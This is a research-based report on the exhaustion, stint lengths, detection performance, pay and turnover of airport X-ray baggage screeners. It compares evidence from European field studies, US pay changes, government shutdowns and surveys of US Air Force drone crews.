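Unlike a safety driver, who has to react at the speed of the traffic, an airport X-ray screener can stop the belt and look at a bag again. Checkpoint managers therefore have unusual control over how many images a screener sees per minute, how long a stint lasts and what the screener does between stints. The X-ray systems log screeners' decisions, so researchers can measure how these choices affect detection, but they know much less about how the choices affect the screeners themselves.

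### Exhausted but still in the job

The best evidence on screeners' exhaustion is Baeriswyl and colleagues' European survey of 1,127 people who inspected cabin baggage at checkpoints.

| Measure | Average score | Correlation with exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (constant time pressure) | 3.30 out of 4 | 0.40 |
| Supervisor support | 2.53 out of 5 | −0.27 |
| Conflict between work and family life | 3.75 out of 5 | 0.61 |
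| Job satisfaction | 2.74 out of 5 | −0.37 |

The workforce looked stable by length of service, with about 65 percent of the screeners having worked for the company for seven years or more, but average exhaustion was 3.40 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). If the scores followed a bell curve, about 69 percent of the screeners scored above the midpoint. The survey did not include other airport staff, so it cannot show whether screeners were more exhausted than baggage handlers on the same shifts.

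Longer-serving screeners were slightly more exhausted (a correlation of 0.12) and clearly less satisfied (−0.26). If mainly exhausted screeners had left, those who stayed should have been less exhausted than the newcomers. Exhaustion may build up over the years, or seniority may keep people in a job they no longer like.

Workload and supervisor support together explained 22 percent of the variation in exhaustion. Adding work-family conflict raised this to 49 percent, but some of the increase may be because the conflict questions partly measure exhaustion too. One of them is whether the demands of work interfere with home life, and someone who comes home exhausted will probably say yes.

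The survey also did not test the strain of watching itself, because its only workload question was about time pressure. Baeriswyl and colleagues suggest that future studies examine the need for constant attention and the effect of difficult passengers. They left out 153 screeners who spent some or most of their time on hold baggage. Airports have long screened hold baggage in separate rooms, according to *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024). Comparing the hold-baggage screeners with the others might have given a first hint of whether the images or the passengers are more tiring.

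### What supervisors can do

In the survey, supervisor support meant practical and emotional help, such as a willingness to listen to problems at work. Screeners who reported more of it were less exhausted and more satisfied, and had less conflict between work and family. The average support score was below the midpoint. Baeriswyl and colleagues recommend investing in support because workload is often hard to reduce quickly.

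They also expect supervisors to help by arranging shifts that suit family life. Screeners on fixed shifts and part-time screeners reported less conflict between work and family life, but neither group was noticeably less exhausted than other screeners. Employers have good reason to offer such shifts, but should not count on them to reduce exhaustion.

Exhausted people may judge their supervisors more harshly, so an employer could test whether support reduces exhaustion by training the supervisors of some teams before others and comparing how exhaustion changes in each group. The employer could also use the X-ray logs to check whether the teams differed in the number of images per minute, which the survey did not measure.

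### Where the 20-minute limit comes from

Under European Union rules, people screening cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then spend at least ten minutes away from images (Schwaninger and Hardmeier, 2018). The rule does not guarantee a rest from work during this time, and screeners at a checkpoint usually spend it on other tasks, such as helping passengers unpack or searching bags by hand.

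Under this rule, keeping one screen continuously staffed takes 1.5 people. This adds little staffing at a checkpoint, where screeners can spend their time away from the screen on other tasks that need doing anyway. It is more awkward in a remote room, where they have to walk back to the checkpoint or wait with nothing to do. With 40-minute stints and the same ten minutes away from the screen, one screen would need only 1.25 people.

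The limit probably comes from general vigilance research rather than from studies of X-ray screening, according to Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023). Buser's source is a conversation with an airport security expert, so this origin is uncertain.

The classic vigilance experiments are a poor match for X-ray screening. In those experiments, a signal disappears if the watcher looks away, but a knife in an X-ray image is still there when the screener looks back. The screener also has to make a decision about every bag. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* describes a similar case, in which radiologists could also take as long as they needed over each image, within reason, and mostly improved as they worked through mammograms.

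### An hour without a break

*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) reports an experiment that also appears in Buser's thesis. In the experiment, 71 professional screeners inspected X-ray images of bags in two one-hour sessions, three to five weeks apart. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, while the other worked without breaks. Half of the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other.

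The researchers had to separate screeners' ability to recognise threats from their willingness to report them. A screener who stops every doubtful bag will catch more threats but also delay more harmless passengers. Their measure of ability combines the hit rate, the share of threats caught, with the false alarm rate, the share of harmless bags stopped:

ability = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

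Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and s adjusts for bags with threats varying more than harmless ones in how suspicious they look. The experiment gave an s of about 0.65. On this measure, a screener who catches 90 percent of threats and stops 20 percent of harmless bags is as good at recognising threats as one who catches 78 percent and stops 5 percent. An employer who looked only at the hit rate would wrongly conclude that the second screener was worse.

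Screeners' detection ability did not fall during the hour, with or without breaks. It rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because they were getting used to the task. Breaks made no measurable difference to detection, but screeners who worked without them reported more distress. Sterchi (2023), in *Should security officers be limited to 20 minutes of X-ray image screening?*, calls the increase in distress small. It may have been small in questionnaire points, but the published statistics imply a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is substantial compared with the usual differences between people.

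Lack of rest may not be the only reason for the distress. The group without breaks responded faster to bags containing threats even in the first 20 minutes, before the other group's first break. The researchers suspect that knowing no break would come was stressful in itself.

The experiment was also too small to detect a drop of two percentage points in the hit rate. Screeners saw far more threats than they would at work, where missing one could be disastrous. Two one-hour sessions also cannot show what happens when people work this way several times a day for months.

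### Longer stints at a working airport

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer screening sessions with real passengers' bags for about four months. In a remote room near a checkpoint, 22 screeners could inspect images for up to an hour, or stop sooner if they felt tired. Another 19 kept to the usual 20-minute sessions. The national aviation authority allowed this on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped the trial if security was at risk.

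The longer sessions averaged 35 minutes. The two groups caught almost the same share of test threats, 85.5 and 85.7 percent. Within the long-session group, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners were handling many images per minute. They also became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues interpret this as screeners unconsciously saving effort by spending less time on each image as the session goes on.

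They also describe an Australian study by Meuter and Lacherez, who analysed stints of up to 30 minutes. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images per minute, their hit rate fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30, so the share of threats they missed more than doubled. The 2020 paper by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger reports a fall of only about two points in the same study. The size of the fall is therefore unclear, but in both accounts it happened under high workload.

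The European field study found no increase in distress, and the screeners with longer sessions reported more engagement. But only 40 people filled in the questionnaire, and a comparison of that size would fail to detect a difference as large as the one found in the laboratory more than a third of the time. The screeners were also free to stop, which may have protected them, so a compulsory 40-minute session could be more stressful.

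Buser and colleagues suggest considering stints of 30 to 40 minutes. The 15 screeners who answered a final survey considered about 32 minutes ideal and said continuing became difficult after about 39. Where the law allows, an employer could permit these longer stints at quiet times, keep the 20-minute limit when many images are arriving, and let people stop early without giving a reason. Schwaninger co-wrote the survey, the laboratory experiment and the field study, so a trial by an independent team would be especially valuable.

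### Learning to recognise threats

Many everyday objects look unfamiliar in an X-ray image, and a threat may lie at an odd angle or behind something else. Bare explosives, which have no detonator or power source, are especially difficult to recognise because they often look like harmless organic material, according to CASRA (2021), a Zurich research centre. Screeners at busy checkpoints spend an average of three to five seconds on each image, as *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* reports.

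Screeners learn to recognise threats through many hours of practice on computers. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that they need both initial and regular refresher training to maintain their performance. International rules require both. Part of the skill is knowing when to stop looking. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes good screeners as checking every place a threat could be and considering every interpretation of what they see before clearing a bag.

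Real bombs and guns are too rare to provide this practice. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons or explosives to about 1 to 4 percent of real bag images. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed the fake threat. In the 2020 experiment, screeners became less willing to report threats when fewer bags contained one, so adding fake threats should help counter this.

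Fake threats also let supervisors measure how well each screener detects threats at work, but Buser found that a reasonably reliable score requires about 100 fake threats per screener. In the field study, screeners on ordinary 20-minute stints saw an average of 175 in about four months, so reaching 100 would take more than two months. But airports usually assess anyone who has seen at least 20 in six months, according to Latscha and colleagues.

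After 20 fake threats, the measured hit rate of a screener whose true rate is 86 percent could easily be off by 15 points. After 100, the margin is about seven points. A supervisor who disciplines screeners after 20 tests will often choose the wrong ones. It is safer to use early misses for coaching and wait for more results before deciding anything about someone's job.

The scores can also mislead if the fake threats look unrealistic. Buser cites a finding that about a third of them do, which could let screeners spot the editing instead of the weapon. Airports can check for this by having people carry real test objects through the checkpoint.

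### What an employer loses when a good screener leaves

Miss rates vary far more from one screener to another than from one stint to the next. In the two-year study by Latscha and colleagues, the typical screener missed about 13 percent of fake threats at the checkpoint. Under their statistical model, a screener one standard deviation better than average misses about 8 percent, and one standard deviation worse misses about 20 percent. Each extra standard deviation of time at the screen raised the typical miss rate by only about 0.3 percentage points.

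Replacing a strong screener with a weak one could therefore reduce detection by more than any change to breaks would improve it. The employer also loses years of training and must wait months to learn how good the replacement is. At the turnover rates of large US airports in the late 1990s, many recruits would have left before their scores were reliable.

Experience does not explain all of these differences, because people also vary in the visual abilities that the task requires. To the extent that ability explains them, careful selection can replace some of what the employer loses. Long service does not guarantee good performance, and in the European survey it was associated with slightly more exhaustion. An employer should identify its best screeners by performance rather than length of service, and ask them what would make them stay.

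### Moving screeners to a remote room

At some airports, screeners inspect images in a quiet room away from the passengers. Latscha and colleagues compared this with screening at the checkpoint, using data from 1,482 screeners who worked in both settings at a European airport. Over two years, they made decisions on 642,035 fake threats. Their detection rate was 1.14 percentage points higher in the remote room, which means they missed 8.7 percent fewer threats. They also spent about 0.6 seconds longer on images in which they missed a threat.

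The remote room was much quieter than the checkpoint, averaging 32 decibels compared with 65, and screeners there did not face a queue of impatient passengers. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports a luggage-screening simulation in which some people had five seconds per image and others had ten. Latscha and colleagues cite this work as evidence that time pressure worsens performance.

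But the screeners in the remote room may have stopped more bags because they did not have to watch the queue grow, not because they had become better at recognising threats. The airport's system did not record false alarms, so Latscha and colleagues could not rule this out. An employer considering a remote room should count the extra manual searches as well as the extra threats detected.

Quiet also did not stop the hit rate from falling during a stint. It fell by a similar amount in both settings, and more steeply when screeners had many images to inspect. Remote rooms often receive images from several lanes, so when few bags arrive at one lane, the system can send the screener images from another. This makes better use of staff but removes short pauses. An airport that combines this steadier flow of images with longer stints would create the conditions in which detection falls most.

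Latscha and colleagues did not measure strain. Working remotely could reduce strain by keeping screeners away from difficult passengers, but it may also give them less contact with colleagues and supervisors. In the four-month field study, the remote room usually had only one or two people in it. Support from supervisors was associated with lower exhaustion in the European survey, so supervisors should visit remote staff regularly instead of managing them only through their scores. The screeners in the two-year study alternated between the remote room and the checkpoint, so its results may not apply to people who spend every shift in the room.

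### When software looks for threats too

Automated systems can mark parts of an X-ray image that might contain explosives. This helps screeners find bare explosives, which are hard to recognise even with training. Newer systems use AI to look for other prohibited items, and how much they help depends partly on whether screeners trust them the right amount.

Explaining the software may not be enough to achieve this. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, randomly divided 33 screeners into groups to test the effect of giving them facts about an AI detection system. Staufer and colleagues concluded that such facts can increase trust among people who like working with technology but lower it among those who do not. The study was small, but it suggests that a standard briefing could lead some screeners to trust the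 software too much and others to ignore it.

Supervisors could instead show screeners which threats the software has caught and missed in images from their own checkpoint. They could then compare how often each screener overrules a correct warning or clears a bag containing a threat the software missed. These results would show which screeners need coaching, and whether they should rely on the software more or less.

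As with CCTV, it is still uncertain whether automated detection makes screening less tiring. Managers could use the time saved to give each screener more images, so an employer who wants to reduce strain should keep the number of images per minute the same when introducing the software.

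## Pay, job security and turnover among airport screeners

Employers of airport screeners have changed pay and job security several times, while the work of finding weapons in bags has stayed much the same. These changes come close to natural experiments, which researchers can use to estimate the effects of pay and job security. Turnover among screeners at 19 large US airports averaged 126 percent a year in 1998–99, according to GAO's *Long-Standing Problems Impair Airport Screeners’ Performance* (2000). By 2024 it was 8.6 percent among federal screeners nationwide, according to figures Kelley gave Congress.

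### Paid less than fast-food staff

Until 2002, US airlines were responsible for screening and mostly hired security companies to do it. *Living Wages and Economic Performance* (Reich, Hall and Jacobs, 2003), a study of San Francisco's airport, explains that airlines routinely gave the contract to the lowest bidder, so the companies kept wages and benefits to a minimum. Many paid new screeners $6 an hour or less, and some paid the federal minimum wage of $5.15. At one airport GAO visited, screeners started at $6.25 an hour, while staff at a fast-food restaurant started at $7. GAO also describes an airport where 114 of the 167 screeners hired in three months of 1999 had quit.

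The Federal Aviation Administration and the industry blamed turnover on low wages, poor benefits and the daily stress of the job. That was only their opinion, but differences between airports suggest that the task was not the main cause. Screeners followed the same federal rules everywhere, yet turnover was 11 times as high in St Louis as in Honolulu. Around Washington, it was 47 percent at Reagan National, 90 percent at Dulles and 155 percent at Baltimore. The strain of looking at X-ray images is unlikely to vary that much within one region. GAO did not publish wages for each airport, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the difference came from pay.

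GAO also visited five countries where officials put turnover at about 50 percent or less.

| Country | Screeners' hourly pay in US dollars | What else GAO reported |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | $14 to $15 | Turnover under 4 percent at the main airport |
| United Kingdom | About $8 | Some airports hired screeners directly and gave them varied duties |
| Netherlands | At least $7.50 | At least 25 percent more than fast-food pay, according to screeners |
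| France | About $5.80 to start, at one company | An extra month's salary for staying a year |
| Canada | About $5.34 to start | More than the starting pay at an airport fast-food restaurant |
| United States | Often $5.15 to $6 to start | Often less than fast-food pay |

French and Canadian screeners earned about as much per hour as American ones, so higher wages alone cannot explain why fewer of them left. The pay available in other jobs may matter more than the hourly rate. Screeners in all five foreign countries had better benefits or public health care than American screeners, and most had longer training. GAO could not determine which of these differences reduced turnover, and officials were reluctant to give it detailed figures.

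The French company pays a bonus worth about 8 percent of a year's pay, but only to people who stay. An employer who loses most recruits in the first few months could try a similar bonus, though GAO has no data on how well the French one worked.

### San Francisco raises pay by 55 percent

In January 2000, San Francisco's Airport Commission approved minimum standards for everyone working in secure areas. From April, security contractors had to pay at least $9 an hour with health insurance and 12 paid days off, or $10.25 without these benefits. In January 2001 the minimum rose by a dollar. The average screener's pay went from $6.45 to $10 an hour, or from $13,400 to $20,800 a year. Including the new benefits, total compensation rose by 75 percent.

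Reich and colleagues surveyed the screening companies and found that annual turnover fell from 94.7 percent in April 2000 to 18.7 percent in June 2001. The starting figure is uncertain, because they also put turnover before the change at about 80 percent in their summary, and the federal figure for San Francisco in 1998–99 was 110 percent. Turnover fell by 77 to 83 percent, whichever starting figure is right.

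The final figure of 18.7 percent is more doubtful. The airport's security-badge records for June 2001 show that 16 percent of screeners had been in the job for less than six months. If the workforce was not growing, at least that many must have left and been replaced in that time, which is an annual turnover of at least 32 percent. The 18.7 percent figure could still be right if the number of screeners grew by nearly 7 percent over those months, which is possible because the airport was expanding its terminals. Even a fall from 95 to 32 percent would be very large.

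Reich and colleagues also used the badge records to estimate how fast companies had replaced their current staff. For screeners, the annual rate rose from 33.9 percent over the three years ending in May 2000 to 40.1 percent over the three years ending in May 2001. These estimates give little support to the fall in turnover that employers reported. They do not disprove it, because most of the second period came before the new standards and the method counts growth as replacement.

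In the badge records, almost 19 percent of the screeners had been in the job for more than five years. If everyone had been equally likely to leave at the old rate, only about 2 percent would have stayed that long. The records may have included some former employees who had not returned their badges, but they listed only about 4 percent more screeners and baggage porters than employers reported, too few to explain the difference. San Francisco therefore had a stable core of screeners, while other posts had to be refilled repeatedly, and the new standards probably reduced turnover mainly among newcomers.

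### What else changed in San Francisco

Besides changing pay, the airport required screeners to have a high school diploma and about 40 hours of training, and made it easier for workers to join a union. Over two years, 2,400 workers at 21 firms gained union representation. Training may have changed less than the rule required, because employers told Reich and colleagues that they gave new screeners an average of 16 hours of formal training. The federal minimum at the time was 12 hours in the classroom, plus practice on the job.

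The local economy also weakened from late 2000, which may have made people less willing to quit. Turnover in the airport's shops and restaurants fell by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2 percent, although the new standards affected them only indirectly. If the economy had reduced screeners' turnover by the same proportion, the rate would have fallen from 95 to about 63 percent. The package of pay, benefits and other changes is the most plausible explanation for the rest of the fall.

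Other jobs at the airport help to show how closely turnover followed pay.

| Job | Rise in average hourly pay | Turnover before | Turnover after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | 55% | 94.7% | 18.7% |
| Baggage and ramp worker | 18% | 36.9% | 27.8% |
| Customer service agent | 17% | 36.2% | 34.6% |
| Cabin cleaner | 15% | 16.3% | 9.2% |

Screeners had by far the largest pay rise and the largest fall in turnover. But among the other three jobs, cabin cleaners had the smallest pay rise and the largest proportional fall in turnover. These figures are evidence that a large pay rise greatly reduces turnover, but an employer can't use them to predict the effect of a rise of 10 or 20 percent.

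One contractor employed more than ten times as many people in San Francisco as at a nearby airport where wages were still low. It had the same number of vacancies at both, but received 10 to 15 applications in San Francisco for every one or two at the other airport, and its recruiters spent three-quarters of their time finding workers for the other airport.

### Lower turnover, more stress

Turnover in San Francisco fell, but many workers said the job had become harder. Among workers covered by the standards, 43 percent reported more stress than before and 13 percent reported less. Some answered after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which clearly made airport work more stressful, but 37 percent of those who answered before the attacks also reported more stress. Half said the job required more skill, and 44 percent said they put in more effort.

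Reich and colleagues collected only 103 questionnaires, and union organisers helped recruit the respondents, so the percentages are rough. Respondents also had to recall how stressed they had been before, which is less reliable than asking them at both times. Still, the fall in turnover does not show that strain had fallen too.

Low pay could also harm screeners' attention by pushing them into second jobs. San Francisco officials reported that some screeners worked several jobs at the airport to cover their living costs, and the officials worried about whether these screeners could stay alert. But workers covered by the standards reported that their total hours across all jobs stayed mostly the same after the pay rise. An employer who raises pay to reduce tiredness should therefore ask watchers about their other jobs both before and after the rise.

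### What the pay rise saved

Reich and colleagues estimate that replacing a worker costs an average of $4,275, counting recruitment, background checks, training and the time a newcomer takes to become productive. In San Francisco, each screening post had about 0.76 fewer departures a year after the change, which would save about $3,250. That is 44 percent of the $7,400 increase in a screener's annual pay, and less than a third of the increase in pay and benefits combined.

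The pay rise would have paid for itself, without counting benefits, only if each departure cost about $9,700. The $4,275 estimate comes mainly from studies of hotel, restaurant and shop workers, so it may be wrong for screeners. It is probably too low for any watching job that requires months of training. According to Nextgov's *TSA turnover alarms lawmakers* (2019), the TSA spent $75 million training more than 9,000 new officers in fiscal 2017, or about $8,000 each. About a fifth left within six months, so roughly $15 million went on training them.

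Higher pay may also attract better recruits. *The Impact of Wages and Turnover on Security and Safety in Airports* (Gallear, 2017), a literature review for the San Francisco Airport Commission, reports that the share of new hires who failed training fell from 13 percent before the pay rise to 2 percent in 2001. The drop is hard to attribute to pay alone, since the training and hiring standards changed too.

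### Whether lower turnover improves detection

Experienced screeners should find more weapons, but the statistical evidence from US airports is weak. Reich and colleagues compared the number of security breaches detected at large airports in 1998 and 1999 with screener turnover and passenger numbers. They obtained this equation:

breaches detected = 134.81 − 0.615 × turnover (percent) + 0.005 × passengers (thousands)

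Among airports with the same number of passengers, each additional percentage point of turnover was associated with 0.615 fewer detected breaches over the two years. A 76-point fall in turnover, as in San Francisco, would correspond to about 47 more detected breaches.

The data came from only 15 airports according to the text, or 16 according to the table. The result was significant at the 90 percent level but not at the usual 95 percent. With 16 airports, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of a 76-point fall runs from about five fewer detections to 98 more. Reich and colleagues also describe the coefficient as a 0.62 percent fall in detections, and Gallear repeats this, but the equation gives a number of breaches, not a percentage.

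More seriously, nobody knew how many breaches the screeners missed. Suppose passengers try to carry 200 weapons through one airport and screeners find half of them, while at another, passengers try to carry 100 and screeners find 80 percent. The first airport has 100 detections and the second has 80, although the second airport's screeners are much better. Reich and colleagues had to assume that passengers attempted breaches at the same rate everywhere. Their data also mixed checkpoint breaches with incidents elsewhere in the airport.

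Another difficulty is that the equation counts everyone who boards a plane, including connecting passengers, who usually aren't screened again. An airport where half the passengers are connecting will have about half as many detections per passenger as one with none, even if its screeners are just as good. Reich and colleagues mention this problem but say it makes hub airports look better, when it should make them look worse. Atlanta, which they name as a hub, also had one of the highest turnover rates, so connecting passengers could produce at least part of the apparent effect.

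Planted tests avoid the problem because the testers know how many objects they hid. The Federal Aviation Administration and one of the five countries GAO visited both tested screeners in 1998, using the same objects and procedures. The other country's screeners found more than twice the share of objects that American screeners found. Any of the differences in pay, training or turnover could have contributed to the gap. GAO could not name the country.

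New workers at Seattle's airport broke security rules more often than experienced ones. A port study cited by Gallear found 12.7 violations per 1,000 new workers in 2010–14, compared with 7.1 per 1,000 among those with at least a year's service. The study covered many airport jobs and counted rules that the workers themselves broke, so it does not show that new screeners miss more weapons. To find out, an employer should track each screener's results on planted tests over time. Comparing new screeners with experienced ones could mislead, because poor screeners may be more likely to leave.

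### The federal pay rise of 2023

After the 2001 attacks, the federal government took over screening at nearly all US airports. It advertised starting jobs at $23,600 to $35,400 a year. Before the takeover, a full-time screener paid $6 an hour earned about $12,500 a year. Turnover was far lower under the new system (the inspector general's audit found 17 percent in fiscal 2017), but the government had also raised hiring and training standards, so higher pay may not be the only reason.

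The TSA gave its officers a large pay rise in July 2023. By Kelley's figures, attrition fell from 17.1 percent in 2022 to 8.6 percent in 2024, which is about 4,250 fewer departures a year in a workforce of 50,000.

These two annual figures cannot show whether the fall in turnover began before or after pay rose. If it began before, officers may have stayed because they expected the raise or because other employers were hiring less. Monthly figures would help to separate these explanations. Comparing officers who received large and small raises would also help, because a weak job market should affect both groups.

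Screeners also had complaints that higher pay could not resolve. Nextgov reports that the president of the officers' union asked Congress in 2019 to give screeners the same legal protections as many other federal employees, including collective bargaining and due process. Reich and colleagues write that when the federal system began, it was unclear whether screeners could even file a grievance if managers told them to operate equipment for longer than the standard allowed. A limit on time spent watching protects screeners only if they can object when a supervisor ignores it.

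Turnover also has some local causes. The acting inspector general told Congress that smaller airports had the highest attrition rates, and that problems with retention and training weakened security. An employer with several sites should find out why people leave each one before spending its whole budget on a general pay rise.

### When the pay stops

Government shutdowns help show how pay affects screeners, because their pay stops temporarily while their task stays the same. According to CBS News, the shutdown that began in February 2026 was the third time in nearly six months that TSA employees had worked without pay.

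Later Department of Homeland Security counts, reported in Reuters' *Over 1,000 US TSA officers have left since start of shutdown*, show how the rate of departures changed. Pay resumed around the end of March, although the shutdown continued, according to 1430 KASI's *TSA Agents Receive First Paycheck In Weeks Amid Continued DHS Shutdown* (2026). The rates below assume a workforce of 50,000. Some are ranges because the department gave only the week of some counts.

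| Period in 2026 | Departures | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February to 9 March, before the first full missed paycheck | 305 | 9% |
| 9 March to the last week of March, mostly without pay | About 155 | 5% to 8% |
| Last week of March to 27 April, mostly after pay resumed | Over 540 | 11% to 15% |
| Whole period | Over 1,000 | About 10% |

The first count came too early to show the effect of losing a full paycheck. Over the whole period, the departure rate was only slightly higher than the 8.6 percent for 2024. More than half of the departures came after pay resumed, perhaps because officers needed time to find another job or because the agency processed resignations late. The count rose by about 220 in roughly the last week, which looks more like late paperwork than a steady trend.

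The counts may not cover the same people. CBS News described the 305 as "employee separations", which could include retirements and staff who were not officers, while the later totals were for officers who had left. If some of the 305 were not officers, more than 155 officers must have left in the second period. Neither source gives the reasons for leaving.

Officers also had new reasons to doubt their job security. In April, President Trump proposed privatising much of the TSA's work and cutting nearly 10,000 employees. At the end of that month, a union representative warned of more resignations as emergency funding for officers' pay ran out (St. George, 2026, *TSA rep warns 'people leaving the agency is accelerating' amid shutdown*). We therefore cannot attribute the late departures to the six unpaid weeks alone.

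The TSA lost about 220 more officers in October and November 2025, when the shutdown took place, than in the same months a year earlier. Nguyen McNeill put total departures for the two months at 1,110, a rise of just over 25 percent. John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, told CBS News that the agency had lost nearly 1,100 officers who resigned because they needed an income. His figure is so close to Nguyen McNeill's that it is probably the same count, and attributing all of those departures to missed pay would overstate the effect about fivefold. If so, dividing his figure by the 43 days of the shutdown, which gives a rate of about 19 percent a year, also overstates the rate, because the departures took place over two full months.

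Absences disrupted airports more immediately than resignations did. The national absence rate averaged 6 percent early in the 2026 shutdown, but some airports had serious shortages. At Houston's Hobby airport, 53 percent of officers were absent on 8 March and 47 percent the next day, and passengers waited more than three hours. Absence averaged 21 percent at New York's Kennedy airport and 13 percent in Pittsburgh. An employer planning for missed pay should check whether each site could operate with half its staff, even if it expects few people to quit.

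Departures leave staffing gaps that last longer, because new officers need four to six months of training before they can work independently. Replacing 1,000 of them takes 330 to 500 person-years of training. An organisation whose funding could lapse can reduce the risk of departures by setting aside money for its watchers' wages. A six-week reserve would be about 12 percent of the annual wage bill.

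## Separating the effect of the task from that of pay, status and scheduling

Screeners' turnover fell when their pay rose, although the work of looking at X-ray images stayed the same. This helps explain why screeners quit, but not what exhausts those who stay. An auditor who finds exhausted people in a monitoring job needs to know whether the watching is the cause. Redesigning the task will do little if the cause is the work schedule, and a pay rise may only persuade exhausted people to stay if the cause is the watching.

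### Why watching might be stressful

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that watching for rare signals is stressful because it is mentally demanding. They reviewed laboratory research on different types of watching task, people's ratings of their own workload, neural measures of the demand for mental resources, and stress. Psychologists had long regarded this kind of watching as undemanding, and thought people missed more signals over time because too little happened to keep them alert.

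People report less engagement and more distress after a session of watching for signals than before it. These changes are larger when the task is harder. Boredom alone does not easily explain this, because an easy watching task is at least as boring as a hard one.

Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, accepts that long periods of watching are stressful but argues that the stress comes from being made to pay attention by someone else, such as an experimenter or an employer. Left alone, most people would soon look away from a screen on which nothing happens. Hancock therefore interprets the drop in detection as a reasonable adjustment to bad conditions rather than a loss of ability. He compares this drop to an iatrogenic disease, one caused by medical treatment, and wants designers to remove the need for enforced watching.

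The decrement among wartime radar observers is consistent with Hancock's point about compulsion. The observers were well motivated, but they were no freer to look away than students in a laboratory.

Both theories predict that someone ordered to watch a quiet screen for an hour will feel worse afterwards, but they differ about what would help. Clearer signals and shorter stints should reduce distress if Warm and colleagues are right. If Hancock is right, letting people choose when to pause should also reduce it, even if they do just as much watching.

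The experiments on X-ray screeners do not settle this. Going without breaks increased distress in the laboratory, but longer sessions did not increase it at a working airport, where screeners could stop when they liked. That freedom could explain the difference, as Hancock's account suggests, but so could less time spent screening, because the airport screeners usually stopped well before the hour was up. An auditor should record the rules on pausing and looking away separately from the rest of the job, because an employer can often change them without changing what is on the screen.

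### Two kinds of comparison

An auditor can test the effect of working conditions by comparing people who do the same task but have different pay, rosters or managers. To test the effect of the task itself, the auditor needs people who do different work under the same conditions. The table shows which of these comparisons can be made from the evidence on each occupation, and adds US Air Force drone crews.

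| Occupation | Same task, different conditions | Same conditions, different task |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray screener | Pay rises and periods without pay | X-ray duty and bag searches, often done by the same people, but without separate measures of strain |
| Air traffic controller | Rosters with different rest periods | Controllers with more and less traffic, which changes the amount of work more than the kind |
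| Ship's officer | Different watch patterns in a simulator | Little |
| Plant operator | Little | Quieter and busier shifts at one nuclear plant, but only nine of them |
| CCTV operator | Council and contract control rooms, if someone compares them | Little |
| Safety driver | Uber's rules before and after the Tempe crash, but many changed at once | More and less reliable cars, but usually at different companies |
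| Drone crew | Full-time and mainly part-time units; a changed roster | Pilots of drones and of ordinary aircraft |

Studies that compare working conditions are much more common than studies that compare tasks, because employers change pay and rosters for their own reasons and researchers can study the results. Few employers give people different tasks while keeping everything else the same. A watcher's colleagues in more active jobs usually have different pay, hours and status as well, so a difference in exhaustion could come from any of these.

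### Drone crews on active duty and in the reserves

Each of the Air Force's Predator and Reaper drones has a pilot and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras. They work at a control station, often in the United States, while the aircraft circles over another country for up to a day. They spend long periods watching video, but they also manoeuvre the aircraft, talk to ground forces and sometimes fire missiles, so the job is less passive than a night shift in a CCTV room. The Air Force has surveyed these crews repeatedly.

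*Facets of Occupational Burnout* (Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas, 2011) surveyed 426 pilots and sensor operators with the General Survey version of the Maslach inventory. Of these, 296 were on active duty and 130 belonged to the National Guard or Reserve, whose members mostly serve part-time.

| | Active duty | Guard and Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| High exhaustion | 26% | 14% |
| High cynicism | 16% | 7% |
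| Low confidence in their effectiveness | 5% | 2% |
| Over 50 hours a week operating drones | 57% | 20% |
| Moderate or large share of stress attributed to shift work | 53% | 52% |
| Children at home | 63% | 38% |

Both groups flew the same aircraft, so watching alone is unlikely to explain why active-duty crews were nearly twice as likely to report high exhaustion.

Longer hours probably account for only a small part of the gap. The published figure of 57 percent is doubtful, because the active-duty percentages for hours add up to 109. If the mistake is in that category, the correct figure is about 48 percent. In a later survey of drone crews, working more than 50 hours a week raised the odds of high distress by a factor of about 1.6. If it raised the odds of exhaustion by the same factor, giving the Guard and Reserve crews active-duty hours would raise their exhaustion rate from 14 to about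 16 percent, still far below the active-duty rate of 26 percent.

Something else must explain most of the difference. Active-duty crews were more likely to complain about remote bases, long commutes and unclear careers. Many had trained to fly ordinary aircraft before the Air Force assigned them to drones against their wishes, and they did not know whether they could go back. Being forced into a job is different from the compulsion that concerns Hancock, which is having to keep watching, and an employer should ask about both.

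The comparison has weaknesses. About half of the Guard and Reserve participants were over 40, a much larger share than on active duty, and fewer had children at home. Ouma and colleagues had decided in advance that a gap between average scores would be relevant to operations only if it reached half a standard deviation. The gaps were 0.42 for exhaustion and 0.37 for cynicism, so neither reached that threshold.

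### What drone crews complain about

*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compares surveys of 670 drone crew members in 2010 and 1,094 in 2012. An estimated 39 percent of the crews responded to the first and 49 percent to the second. In 2010, the main sources of stress were long hours and too few staff, followed by rotating shifts, balancing war with home life, and badly designed workstations. Sustaining vigilance came fifth. In 2012, the crews complained most about staffing, hours, shifts and extra administrative work, and vigilance was not among their main complaints.

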